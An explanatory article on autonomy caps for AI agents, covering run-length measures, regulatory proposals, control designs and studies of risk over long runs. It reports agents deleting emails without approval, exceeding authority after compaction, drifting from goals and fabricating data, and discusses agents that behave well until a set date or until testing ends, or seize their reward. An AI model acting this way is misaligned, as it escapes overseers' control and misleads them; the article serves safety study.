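# Limiting how long AI agents run without a human: autonomy caps as a safety measure

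## What an autonomy cap is and the argument for it

An autonomy cap is a fixed limit on how much an AI agent may do before it must stop or get a person's approval. Developers can limit the agent's time, number of actions, computing power, or spending, or restrict what it may access or change. Researchers have proposed such caps as a safety measure, reasoning that an agent that must report back regularly has less opportunity to go badly wrong between reports.

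A programmer might give a coding agent a job at 6 p.m., such as moving a company's billing code to a new database, and go home. Without a cap, the agent edits the code, runs the tests and fixes what failed until it judges the job finished at 4 a.m. If it misreads the instructions at 6.40 p.m. and starts rewriting records it should have left alone, everything after that builds on the mistake, and the programmer doesn't find out until morning. With a one-hour cap, the agent stops at 7 p.m., with only twenty minutes of bad work to undo. But the programmer isn't there at 7 p.m. either, so the job waits until morning, a tenth done. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this kind of delay in a setting where several agents need answers from one person, who is available only now and then and can answer one question at a time.

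Agents do sometimes run overnight. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five research agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft. They received no research advice and did not request permission for anything. The human only supplied an access key and opened a terminal.

Most runs are far shorter. In *AgentTime*, a benchmark of 222 tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) let three recent models work with no time limit and recorded median times of 13, 10 and 6 minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, and that in early January 2026 only one stretch in a thousand went much past 45 minutes. A one-hour cap would have interrupted only the rare long runs, which are the ones that worry supporters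 of caps.

### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop: it issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The harness is the ordinary software that runs this loop and supplies the tools, the memory and the limits. A cap, strictly speaking, is a forced stop, which the harness can impose whatever the model would have done next, but a request in the prompt cannot. Models vary in how closely they follow such requests. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a stated time, GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, while Fable 5.1 ended only 4% of its runs that close.

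A run is the stretch of work between one human input and the next. During the overnight research experiment, usage limits halted the agents, and a manager agent restarted them with a fixed message twelve times. No person looked at anything during those pauses, so they did not divide the work into shorter runs in any sense that helps safety.

A checkpoint is a point at which a person must review or approve the work before the agent continues. Some caps lead to a checkpoint, and others end the run. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes a cap that can do either. It limits spending by a coding agent and its subagents, which are agents started by another agent to do part of its task. If a user is present when the limit is reached, the software offers to raise it so the agent can continue from where it stopped. In an unattended job, the run ends. GitHub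 calls this a soft cap because a response already under way finishes first, so the total can slightly exceed the limit.

Developers often combine caps with other controls that are easy to confuse with them. Permissions determine which actions an agent may take, and a cap limits how long it may keep taking them. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that confines where an agent's actions can have effects. GitHub pairs one with a firewall that by default restricts its cloud agent's internet access. An off-switch works only if somebody presses it, while a cap stops the agent without anyone having to decide. Training-compute thresholds classify models by how much computing was used to train them. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These thresholds don't limit what a model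 does in any particular run.

### Three meanings of length

A cap of "one hour" is ambiguous because people who write about agents use "length" to mean three different quantities. Capping one of them may do little to limit the others.

Wall-clock time is the time that passes for a person watching. A timer in the harness measures it, and most people assume this meaning when they hear that an agent "ran for an hour".

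Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, uses it to define a model's task horizon, which is the human-equivalent length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the common reading that a model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR (2026) points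 out that most months-long human projects involve collaboration, which its self-contained tasks leave out, so it is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could work for three years with a manager's normal feedback or with none.

The remaining sense is how far ahead an agent plans. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) is mainly about "long-term planning agents", future systems that would plan over long periods far better than people do. Planning distance need not match either kind of time. An agent that can keep notes could spend ten minutes on one step of a months-long plan, while another could work for ten hours without planning beyond the next failed test.

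Some arithmetic shows how much a short run can hold. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and found the agents 88.3% faster, which the trade publication PPC Land explains as 88.3% less time. An agent that needs 11.7% of a person's time works at 1 ÷ 0.117, or about 8.5 times human speed. In ten minutes it gets through some 85 minutes of human work. Now let the harness split the job among six such agents working side by side:

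6 agents × 10 minutes × 8.5 ≈ 510 minutes, or eight and a half hours.

That is a full working day's output in about the time it takes to make a cup of coffee. The sum assumes that the job divides cleanly into six and that the agents lose no time coordinating. By METR's definition, each of the six tasks would take a person under an hour and a half, so the total doesn't show whether the agents could manage a problem that takes one person a whole day. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* also found that the agents produced lower-quality work and sometimes fabricated data to cover gaps. For safety, though, volume can matter by itself, because wrongly deleting a day's worth of files causes the same loss however easy each deletion was.

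Heavy users already run agents in parallel. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of work on Codex, the company's agent, in an average day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. The median employee ran 2.5 hours. Speed can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic offered a fast mode for its Opus 4.6 model that produced output 2.5 times as quickly, so a ten-minute cap would have allowed up to 2.5 times as much output.

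Clock time can also mislead in the other direction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 158 runs in which they had asked GPT-6 Astra to work for a set period. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

### Limits of ability and limits of permission

An AI agent's runs may be short because it cannot do longer tasks or because it is not allowed to. A weaker model that loses track of its task after twenty minutes cannot carry out a week-long scheme, so no rule is needed to prevent one. This protection is weakening as agents become able to do longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

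In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that how much autonomy to allow an agent is a choice separate from how capable it is. They describe five ways of running the same imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request, according to the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, a consultant gives direction when the agent asks for it, and an approver steps in only to clear obstacles or sign off on consequential actions. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. A very capable agent can be at the bottom of this scale if it has to consult its user before every action. In these terms, an autonomy cap limits how long a user may remain an observer.

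There is some evidence that model ability is no longer what keeps most runs short. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its longest Claude Code runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly, without the jumps one would expect at each new release if better models were the whole cause. Over some months inside the company, users went from stepping in 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. I would treat this evidence with caution, because the number of users was growing fast and Anthropic calls run length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. If this reading is right, however, many runs stay short because of habit and default settings, and habits change as users gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any manual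 approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%.

Supporters want a cap to limit how long agents work alone as the agents' own lack of ability stops doing so. Unlike a model's incompetence, which no user can switch off, a cap depends on somebody setting it, enforcing it and continuing to refuse to raise it. For example, a Copilot user working interactively can remove the session limit with a single command.

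### The short-episode argument

The strongest claim for caps is that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe if each of its runs is short enough. Much of the intuition comes from Osogami, who argues that developers can recognise and exclude a single harmful action, and can do much the same for a combination of a few. But nobody can be certain that thousands or millions of actions, each chosen to advance a goal, will be safe together.

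A more modest claim is that caps make catastrophe less likely. This can be true even if there are many exceptions, whereas a single exception would disprove the claim that catastrophe cannot happen under a cap. Both claims rest on five premises, and later sections test each one.

1. **Risk rises with the length of a run.** Longer runs give mistakes time to compound and give a badly aimed plan time to unfold. Against this, some harm takes a single step. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and an agent can do that in its first minute.
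2. **Some measurable quantity tracks what matters about length.** A clock is easy to read, but six fast agents can fit a day's work into ten minutes of it. Counts of actions, computing or money may do better, provided that they follow the capacity for harm.
3. **Checkpoints catch trouble.** Stopping an agent does little good if the person who looks in cannot tell that something is wrong, or has stopped reading. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of agents that work by approval. Each time a reviewer waves bad work through, the next run takes up where the last one ended, and a series of short runs becomes a long one.
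4. **People will adopt the cap, and someone can enforce it.** The programmer who comes in to a job one-tenth done has an obvious reason to ask for a longer limit the next evening. So does every competitor of a company that keeps its limits short.
5. **A cap that is safe today stays safe as models improve.** An hour limits an agent only relative to what it can do in an hour. If next year's agent gets through in that time what this year's does overnight, the number in the settings is the same and the protection is gone, unless checking or other safeguards have improved as well.

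## Proposals to limit how far agents act without a human

In 2025 Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposed that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row, regardless of how its developer built it. Other researchers have proposed banning certain agents, certifying how closely a person must supervise each one, or building AI systems that have no incentive to look beyond a short task. These proposals address different dangers, and some would still allow an agent to run for ten hours.

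### Osogami's rule

Osogami is concerned about human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. Control over its surroundings would help an agent achieve almost any goal, and an advanced agent might gain that control through steps that each look ordinary. Developers would not give agents any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and the law would limit how many of the remaining actions an agent could take in a row.

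In its simplest form, Osogami's rule lets agents take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low existential risk. An agent that hasn't finished after T actions can consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Once the agent's runs of T actions have built up a good enough record, the limit rises to T+1. Osogami expects and intends this to slow the growth of autonomy.

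Safety researchers more often ask whether an action is safe given the current state of the environment. That works in a small simulated world, where a program can see everything, but nobody can see the whole state of the internet, and nobody has a list of the conditions that come before a global catastrophe. The developer does know which actions the agent can take, and software can count them. Osogami thinks computing power would be worse to count, partly because agents can store the results of one computation and reuse them in another.

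A developer would file three documents with the regulator. The first describes the action space, meaning everything the agent may do by itself. The second states the autonomy limit and explains what counts towards it. The third gives the safety evidence from shorter sequences, such as test results and operating records. The counting method matters a lot, because a developer might count only actions with outside effects, like messages and purchases, and ignore each word the model generates while reasoning. Osogami would also set different limits for an agent that controls machinery and one that mainly makes pictures.

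When several agents work together, the regulator would treat their actions as a single action graph, a map of which actions fed into which. Six agents that each take 20 actions on one job would produce a graph of 120 actions, so a developer couldn't get around the limit by splitting the work among subagents. A central controller could count the actions. Independent agents would have to report their actions to one another, and Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

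### Testing the step from T−1 to T

The rule needs some reason to believe that one more action can't turn a very safe run into a dangerous one. In an appendix, Osogami supplies one by imagining that every sequence has a danger score, where zero or below is acceptable. The score is unknown, but Osogami assumes that it changes by no more than the distance between two sequences. Take that distance to be the difference in length. If every run of 1,000 actions scores −1 or lower, then a run of 1,001 actions scores at most

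−1 + 1 = 0

and is just acceptable. A run of 1,002 might score +1, so the developer must gather new evidence at 1,001 before going any further.

In real tasks, risk may not rise smoothly with the number of actions. Suppose an agent copies a company's billing records to a new database, checks the copy, switches the company's software over to it and deletes the originals. If the copy is faulty and the check misses the fault, people can undo the first three actions but not the deletion. No number of three-action runs would cause a permanent loss, but the four-action run would lose the records.

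Osogami excludes cases like this by assuming that the first T−1 actions leave the world in a safe state and that no single action taken from a safe state causes a catastrophe. If the copy is faulty, the state after three actions isn't safe, so the first assumption fails. But somebody would have to inspect the database to know that, and Osogami chose to count actions because people can't reliably inspect the state of the world.

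There is also a gap when an agent runs repeatedly, because Osogami considers starting conditions that would normally occur without the agent, while the agent's second run starts from whatever its first run left behind.

The word "all" is also hard to satisfy. An agent with 20 possible actions can put them together in 20<sup>10</sup> ways over ten steps, or about ten trillion sequences. Developers can only test a sample, and statistics gives a rule for how much a clean sample proves. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

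(1 − p)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N.

Osogami doesn't put a number on "very low". If a regulator chose one failure in a million runs, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure at each length. A large company could manage this for ten-minute runs, since 1,000 agents would finish three million in about three weeks. Raising the limit one action at a time from 10 to 100 would take 90 such rounds, or 270 million runs and about five years. Larger jumps would save time but depend more on the assumption that danger rises smoothly. One in a million is also a weak standard for extinction, because it would allow ten failures a day if people started ten million runs a day.

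The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when the same model does them all. They share one set of parameters and usually one harness, so a flaw that one run doesn't trigger may not be triggered by the others either. If three million runs came in batches of 100 near-copies, they might be no more informative than 30,000 independent runs, and the bound would then be one failure in 10,000 runs.

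Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, also describe how an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions. The European think tank CFG similarly argues that models that keep learning after release may change so much that their original safety tests are no longer relevant. A developer who swaps in a new model has arguably created a different agent, so the count should go back to zero.

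An agent that behaves well until conditions change is harder still to detect through testing. Osogami gives the example of an agent that acts harmlessly until a set date, by which time people have already deployed it. Others might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Casper, Mindermann and Galeev wrote with more than a hundred contributors, treats such behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing today. An agent might also wait for a longer run. If its plan needs 50 actions, it has reason to behave well in runs of 49, and would produce three million clean runs at that length just as a safe agent would. Because the record is equally likely under both explanations, it can't help a regulator choose between them, and adding more clean runs of the same length would not change this.

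The rule is much more useful for ordinary mistakes. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file once in a thousand runs will probably do so within the first few thousand, and a company that lengthens runs gradually will find out while the runs are still short. Osogami offers the scheme as a baseline for further research and doesn't claim that it solves existential risk. That seems about right, because the scheme provides good evidence about frequent, visible errors, and the catastrophes that motivate it are not frequent or visible.

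### Bans on certain kinds of agent

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments stop people from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents if testing can't show that they are safe. They are most worried about agents that learn by reinforcement, where a training process gives a numerical reward for good results and the agent learns to maximise it. Because people can withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent could collect more by taking control of the reward and removing anyone who might interfere than by doing its job.

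Michael Cohen explained the definition in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm that produces plans and favors those it expects to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen thinks some of these agents might be wonderful, but that nobody knows how to make one that could thwart human control and would decline to. If testers offer an agent a real chance to escape, it may take it. Offering a fake chance works only until some agent recognizes that the chance is fake, and testers could not predict when that will happen from years of good results on weaker agents.

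Cohen and colleagues propose that governments enforce the ban through mandatory reporting and controls on production. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so Cohen suggested in the interview that the amount of computing used in training could serve as a crude stand-in. Cohen accepted that the ban would catch some harmless systems, and would relax it once researchers could verify that an advanced planner was safe. The proposal would exempt systems that purely imitate people, on the reasoning that a good imitation pursues goals about as competently as the person would.

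The ban would apply to capable planners regardless of how long they run. It would cover one restricted to ten-minute runs but allow a poor planner to work all week. If the danger is an agent that can wait, this rule addresses it better than a time limit does. But someone would have to decide which agents count as capable planners. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came mainly from imitating human text. Agents that finish jobs amounting to more than a working day are harder to classify, and the ban's scope remains largely undefined until someone classifies them.

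In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that developers should keep to semi-autonomous systems because a fully autonomous agent could override human control (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. Their scale of autonomy has five steps. On the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. On the second, the model chooses between two branches of the program, and on the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs. On the fourth, it also decides whether the program continues, a decision that an autonomy cap removes from the model. On the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

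Coding agents write and run new code all day, so the fifth step, taken literally, would cover products that millions of people use. Its scope therefore depends mostly on the words "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent inside a sandbox with fixed permissions would be allowed whether it ran for ten minutes or ten hours, but the same agent with unrestricted access to a company's servers might not be.

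Mitchell and colleagues reached their conclusion by collecting product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorting the benefits and risks under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that more autonomy can both help and harm some of these values. For example, an agent that needs less guidance can give more help to a blind person on a busy staircase. Their analysis gives good reasons why harm could grow as users hand over control, such as errors that lead to further errors. But it doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy, so regulators can't use it to estimate how much safer a lower level would be.

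### Levels and certificates

A regulator might prefer to restrict how people use capable agents rather than stop people from building them. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose certificates based on their five user roles, from operator to observer. An outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or METR, would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests.

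The certificate would apply to a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool for editing databases, the certificate would lapse and the developer would have to renew it, though minor changes could go through faster. This requirement addresses some of the changes that would make a long record unreliable under Osogami's rule. Other agents could read the certificate before working with its holder.

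To find an agent's level, Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding human help round by round until it succeeds often enough. An agent that passes with no help is at level five, observer. An agent that must consult its user before acting should fail the first round, because no user answers. If it continues anyway and succeeds, the testers learn that it can act without consulting anyone. Approval is a difficulty for this scheme because, as the researchers point out, an agent that needs one simple click from its user to start earning money poses much the same risk as an agent that needs none. The levels also do not limit the time between clicks, so an agent certified for approval could run all night if it met no obstacle.

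*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines another five levels, A0 to A4, and keeps them separate from permission to take part in an action. At A1 an agent can only analyse and propose. At A2 it needs a person's approval, or an equivalent outside confirmation, before taking any consequential action. At A3 it can act alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can delegate some of its authority to other agents. Giving delegation a separate level is sensible, since an agent that must stop after an hour could otherwise start another agent just before its time runs out.

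A single level for a whole agent can still be too coarse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends setting permissions and checkpoints for each class of action, because the same agent may both read files and transfer money. In one of its examples, access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent authority to cancel somebody else's meeting.

### Short tasks by design

All of these proposals restrain an agent from outside. Some earlier researchers tried to design AI systems that would gain nothing from running longer.

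Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out one such design mathematically and called it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. A computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text, types replies and gives it rewards. To leave, the operator must first end the episode, and only then does the door open. BoMAI picks whichever actions it expects to give the largest total of

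r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>,

where the r's are the rewards at each of the m steps in the current episode. The sum has no term for anything later. By the time BoMAI's words can affect the world outside, all the rewards are in, so power over that world adds nothing to the total. The danger the design addresses is the same one that worries Michael Cohen in long-term planners, an agent that seizes control of its own reward.

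An autonomy cap limits how long an agent runs, as BoMAI's short episodes do, but it lacks the other features that make BoMAI safe. A capped agent with a long-term goal still has that goal when its time runs out, and it can leave notes for its next run. BoMAI also learns from one episode to the next, but it gives no weight to rewards in later episodes. The sealed room matters as much as this indifference to later rewards, because an agent with internet access could affect the outside world during an episode and might find a way to raise its reward by doing so. In principle, a week-long episode in the sealed room would be as safe as an hour-long one, but the same guarantee would not hold for an agent that spent even an hour online.

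The designers included the operator to judge work that a program can't score, such as a good argument or a promising research plan, rather than to act as a safeguard. Their safety result holds only in the limit, after the system has learned enough, and no computer could run the algorithm because it would have to simulate the entire world. A practical version would be hard to sell. Cohen conceded in the Center for AI Policy interview that such an agent couldn't deal with the economy at high frequency, which is much of what companies now want agents to do.

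K. Eric Drexler described a looser arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Developers would build many AI services, each with a bounded task, time and resources, instead of one general agent with open-ended goals. A translation service would translate a document and a design service would produce a design, and neither would need long-term plans. However, if whatever joins the services together is itself an agent, the collection could carry out a year-long plan while every service stayed within its bounds. Osogami's action graph would count the whole chain, unlike a separate limit on each service.

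### Limits on particular kinds of work

Some proposals single out one activity as too dangerous to leave to agents, however long they run. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, tried to put this into practice after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They feared that agents doing AI research could sabotage safety work or start unauthorised training runs, and that rapid improvement could outpace governments. They concede that nobody has settled what makes human approval "meaningful", and their own recommendations put more weight on what developers know. By the time agents do most of a company's research, its staff should still understand how their systems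 are trained and tested, and should be able to detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power.

The idea has since reached the US Congress. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites a breach at Hugging Face and asks for enforceable limits on agents' authority more generally, mandatory incident reports, and independent evaluation before deployment.

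Volunteers who maintain open-source software have already adopted limits because they were receiving many poor AI-written contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that popular projects generally accept work done with AI but often forbid contributions from agents acting alone. Starship, a command-line tool, bars any "unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop", and DSPy, a Stanford programming library, closes bot-generated contributions without review and may ban the account. These rules in effect set the permitted run length to zero, since a person has to be involved before anything reaches the maintainers.

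Companies have a different worry, which is paying for long runs that go wrong. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) suggests that they stop thinking of autonomy as a number of hours and treat it as a budget of money, risk and human attention. For each possible plan, a company would estimate

value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention

and choose the plan with the highest result, within its security rules. The company sets the weights λ, μ and ν.

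Invented figures show how much the weights matter. Suppose an overnight run would produce work worth 1,000, at a cost of 100, with an expected loss of 400 and 100 of human attention. Shorter runs with reviews would produce only 900 because of the delays, at the same cost, with an expected loss of 100 and 350 of attention. With every weight at 1, the overnight run has a net value of 400 and the shorter runs 350. If μ, the weight on expected loss, is raised to 2, the overnight run's net value falls to zero and the shorter runs' to 250. A company that bears the whole loss has reason to set μ honestly. If most of the loss would fall on outsiders, the company can justify the overnight run by leaving their losses out of the calculation.

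### Judging oversight by whether people can step in

Critics of fixed limits think that run length is the wrong thing to regulate. A timer interrupts hours of harmless work but doesn't stop an agent from sending an irreversible email in the first minute. They want regulators to ask instead whether a person can see what the agent is doing and stop it in time. Anthropic has urged regulators to take much the same approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists ten principles for managing agents, including interruptibility, legibility and human oversight, but not a fixed limit on run length. It also calls for research on real-time monitoring and on ways to intervene while an agent is running.

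*When Agents Act Unwatched* describes a system in which low-risk actions would go through in batches, and the agent would pause before its first consequential change to show the user the exact effect and the remaining alternatives. The agent would then pause when the user has something to decide, whereas a timer might stop it halfway through reading a file.

A little experimental evidence supports involving a person at the moment an agent acts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested people on a simulated day of 18 agent actions and found that those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they came up. That figure comes from an initial sample of 94 people, only 16 of whom wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. The rules also concerned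 which actions to permit, so the result bears only indirectly on caps. Still, people seem to find it hard to foresee which actions they will object to.

Reed and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the ability to step in will be enough. A person can be responsible for a system only if they both know its risks and can control it. An agent's user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means, may recruit other agents, and can't reliably explain how it reached a decision. The developer knows some of the ways the model fails and the user knows the task, but neither has all the relevant information, so a company could be able to stop an agent without knowing when it should.

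The critics also need to specify how often a person checks the agent's work. An agent working at about 8.5 times human speed makes a full working day's changes in an hour, so a supervisor who checks hourly has a day's work to review each time. A duty to be able to step in therefore needs a maximum time between checks when changes can be undone, and that limit is itself an autonomy cap. Even a short gap is too long for changes that nobody can undo, so the agent has to stop before making them.

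## Whether risk rises with the length of a run

A long run is riskier than a short one simply because it contains more steps. Suppose an agent has a chance p of making a serious error at each step, whatever happened before. It gets through n steps without a serious error with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so its chance of making at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If p is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, the risk is about 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000.

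Now suppose a company caps runs at 100 steps but still wants all 10,000 done. It needs 100 runs, and the chance that they all go well is

(0.9999<sup>100</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.37,

so the risk is still 63%. The stops made no difference because nobody used them to check anything.

Reviews lower the risk if people catch errors before they do lasting damage. If reviewers catch half of the errors in time, the risk over the whole job falls to 39%, and if they catch nine in ten, it falls to just under 10%. Some actions can't be undone, so the share of errors that people can catch in time depends on both the work and the reviewers. A cap can also prevent harm that takes many unreviewed steps in a row, because it interrupts the sequence before the agent completes it.

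### Whether the chance of failure stays the same

Real steps aren't independent, since an agent that has misread its instructions will probably keep misreading them. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, show that the formula still gives a minimum risk. If an agent with a clean record so far always has at least a chance ε of breaking a safety rule at the next opportunity, its chance of doing so within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. They also show that the total risk need not approach certainty if the chance at each opportunity shrinks fast enough. For example, if that chance starts at 0.01% and halves each time, the total never exceeds 0.02%, however long the run.

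Researchers disagree about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the chance of failing is constant for each minute the task would take a person. An agent with a half-life of two hours would then complete half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks, and 80% of tasks that take about 39 minutes. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task.

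Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether risk rises during a run. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step in half of its tasks and a 10% chance in the other half, its average chance of failing at the first step is 5.5%. After 30 steps, it has failed most of the hard tasks, so the remaining ones are mostly easy and the average is down to 1.5%. The failure rate appears to decline even though it never changed within any task. Zhao also describes an anonymous analysis that used repeated attempts at METR's tasks to correct for this effect. It found that failure rates rise during a task, but it had to assume that difficulty doesn't depend on length, which those data can't confirm.

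To test the effect of length more directly, Zhao gave two open-weight models a task in which a program could check every step. In four experiments, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. If serious errors follow the same pattern, 100 short tasks would carry less than the 63% risk of one long task, even without reviews. But the tasks were artificial, and the experiments counted wrong answers, not harm. A wrong answer may be harmless, and an agent can delete somebody else's files while completing its task correctly.

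### Losing track of instructions

Longer runs also leave more text between an instruction and the point when the agent needs to apply it. Shen and colleagues studied cases such as one in which a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies at first, but when the user asks it to continue tidying after a long stretch of unrelated conversation, it starts deleting emails without approval.

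They built 103 such scenarios and ran each one five times in four versions, with a short or long history and with the safety rule either repeated in the latest request or left in the history. With a short history, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of trials. With a long history, it did so in 12.4% of trials when the user didn't repeat the rule and 1.0% when the user did. Four other models available through online services broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7% of trials when it lay far back in a long history. Length was therefore dangerous mainly because the agents overlooked the rule, and repeating a rule is far less disruptive than stopping the run.

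As a run gets longer, agents may stop obeying prohibitions sooner than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials in which 12 models worked through a simulated software fault under eight formatting rules. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth. It included a required incident number every time, so a supervisor who checked only for the number would have seen nothing wrong. Failures rose with the amount of text in the conversation, not the number of turns, and one model, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke the rules. Formatting rules are a convenient stand-in for safety rules, but models may not stop following both at the same rate.

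On very long runs, the instructions may disappear. A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so the harness periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to keep safety rules when it summarised, but 53% of the rules survived one round and 10% survived five. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found slower losses, with about a third of the rules missing after the first round and two thirds after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

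*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested what agents do after such a loss. Agents never exceeded their authority when they had the full conversation or a summary that included the limits on their authority, but they exceeded it in 87% of trials when the summary left those limits out. The experiment used four areas of work that had already produced many violations, so 87% is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary use. A cap that ends the run before the first compaction would avoid the problem, as would a harness that stores the rules separately and restores them after each summary.

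An agent may also remember its instructions and still drift from its goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) had agents trade simulated stocks to meet a set goal, such as maximising profit, while messages urged them towards a different one. Every model they tested drifted to some extent, and the drift was worse in long runs under this pressure.

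Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, which kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. Each model then took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted for 30 steps. Several, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued the drift. In another version, the goal changed partway through and the older model failed to adjust properly before handing over. This version used two lengths of history, and after the longer one only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. Other models often invested new money correctly but failed to sell what the older model had bought.

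Starting a new run may not clear away the mistakes of the last one, because an agent that reads its predecessor's records can inherit its predecessor's drift. In most of these tests, however, the predecessor was a weaker model, so an agent continuing its own work may have less drift to inherit.

### Small steps and persistence

Some harms consist entirely of steps that look ordinary. For example, an agent might disclose private information by reading a customer's file, summarising it and emailing the summary to a team that includes outside contractors. *SafetyDrift* (2026) modelled such sequences as a chain of states in which a violation is a state the agent can't leave. All the agents in its experiments eventually reached a violation if nobody supervised them. This is a weak result, because a chain with a violation always in reach and no safe place to stop must eventually end in a violation.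 A more useful finding is that some kinds of task had a sharp point of no return and others didn't. A cap on the first kind would have to come before that point.

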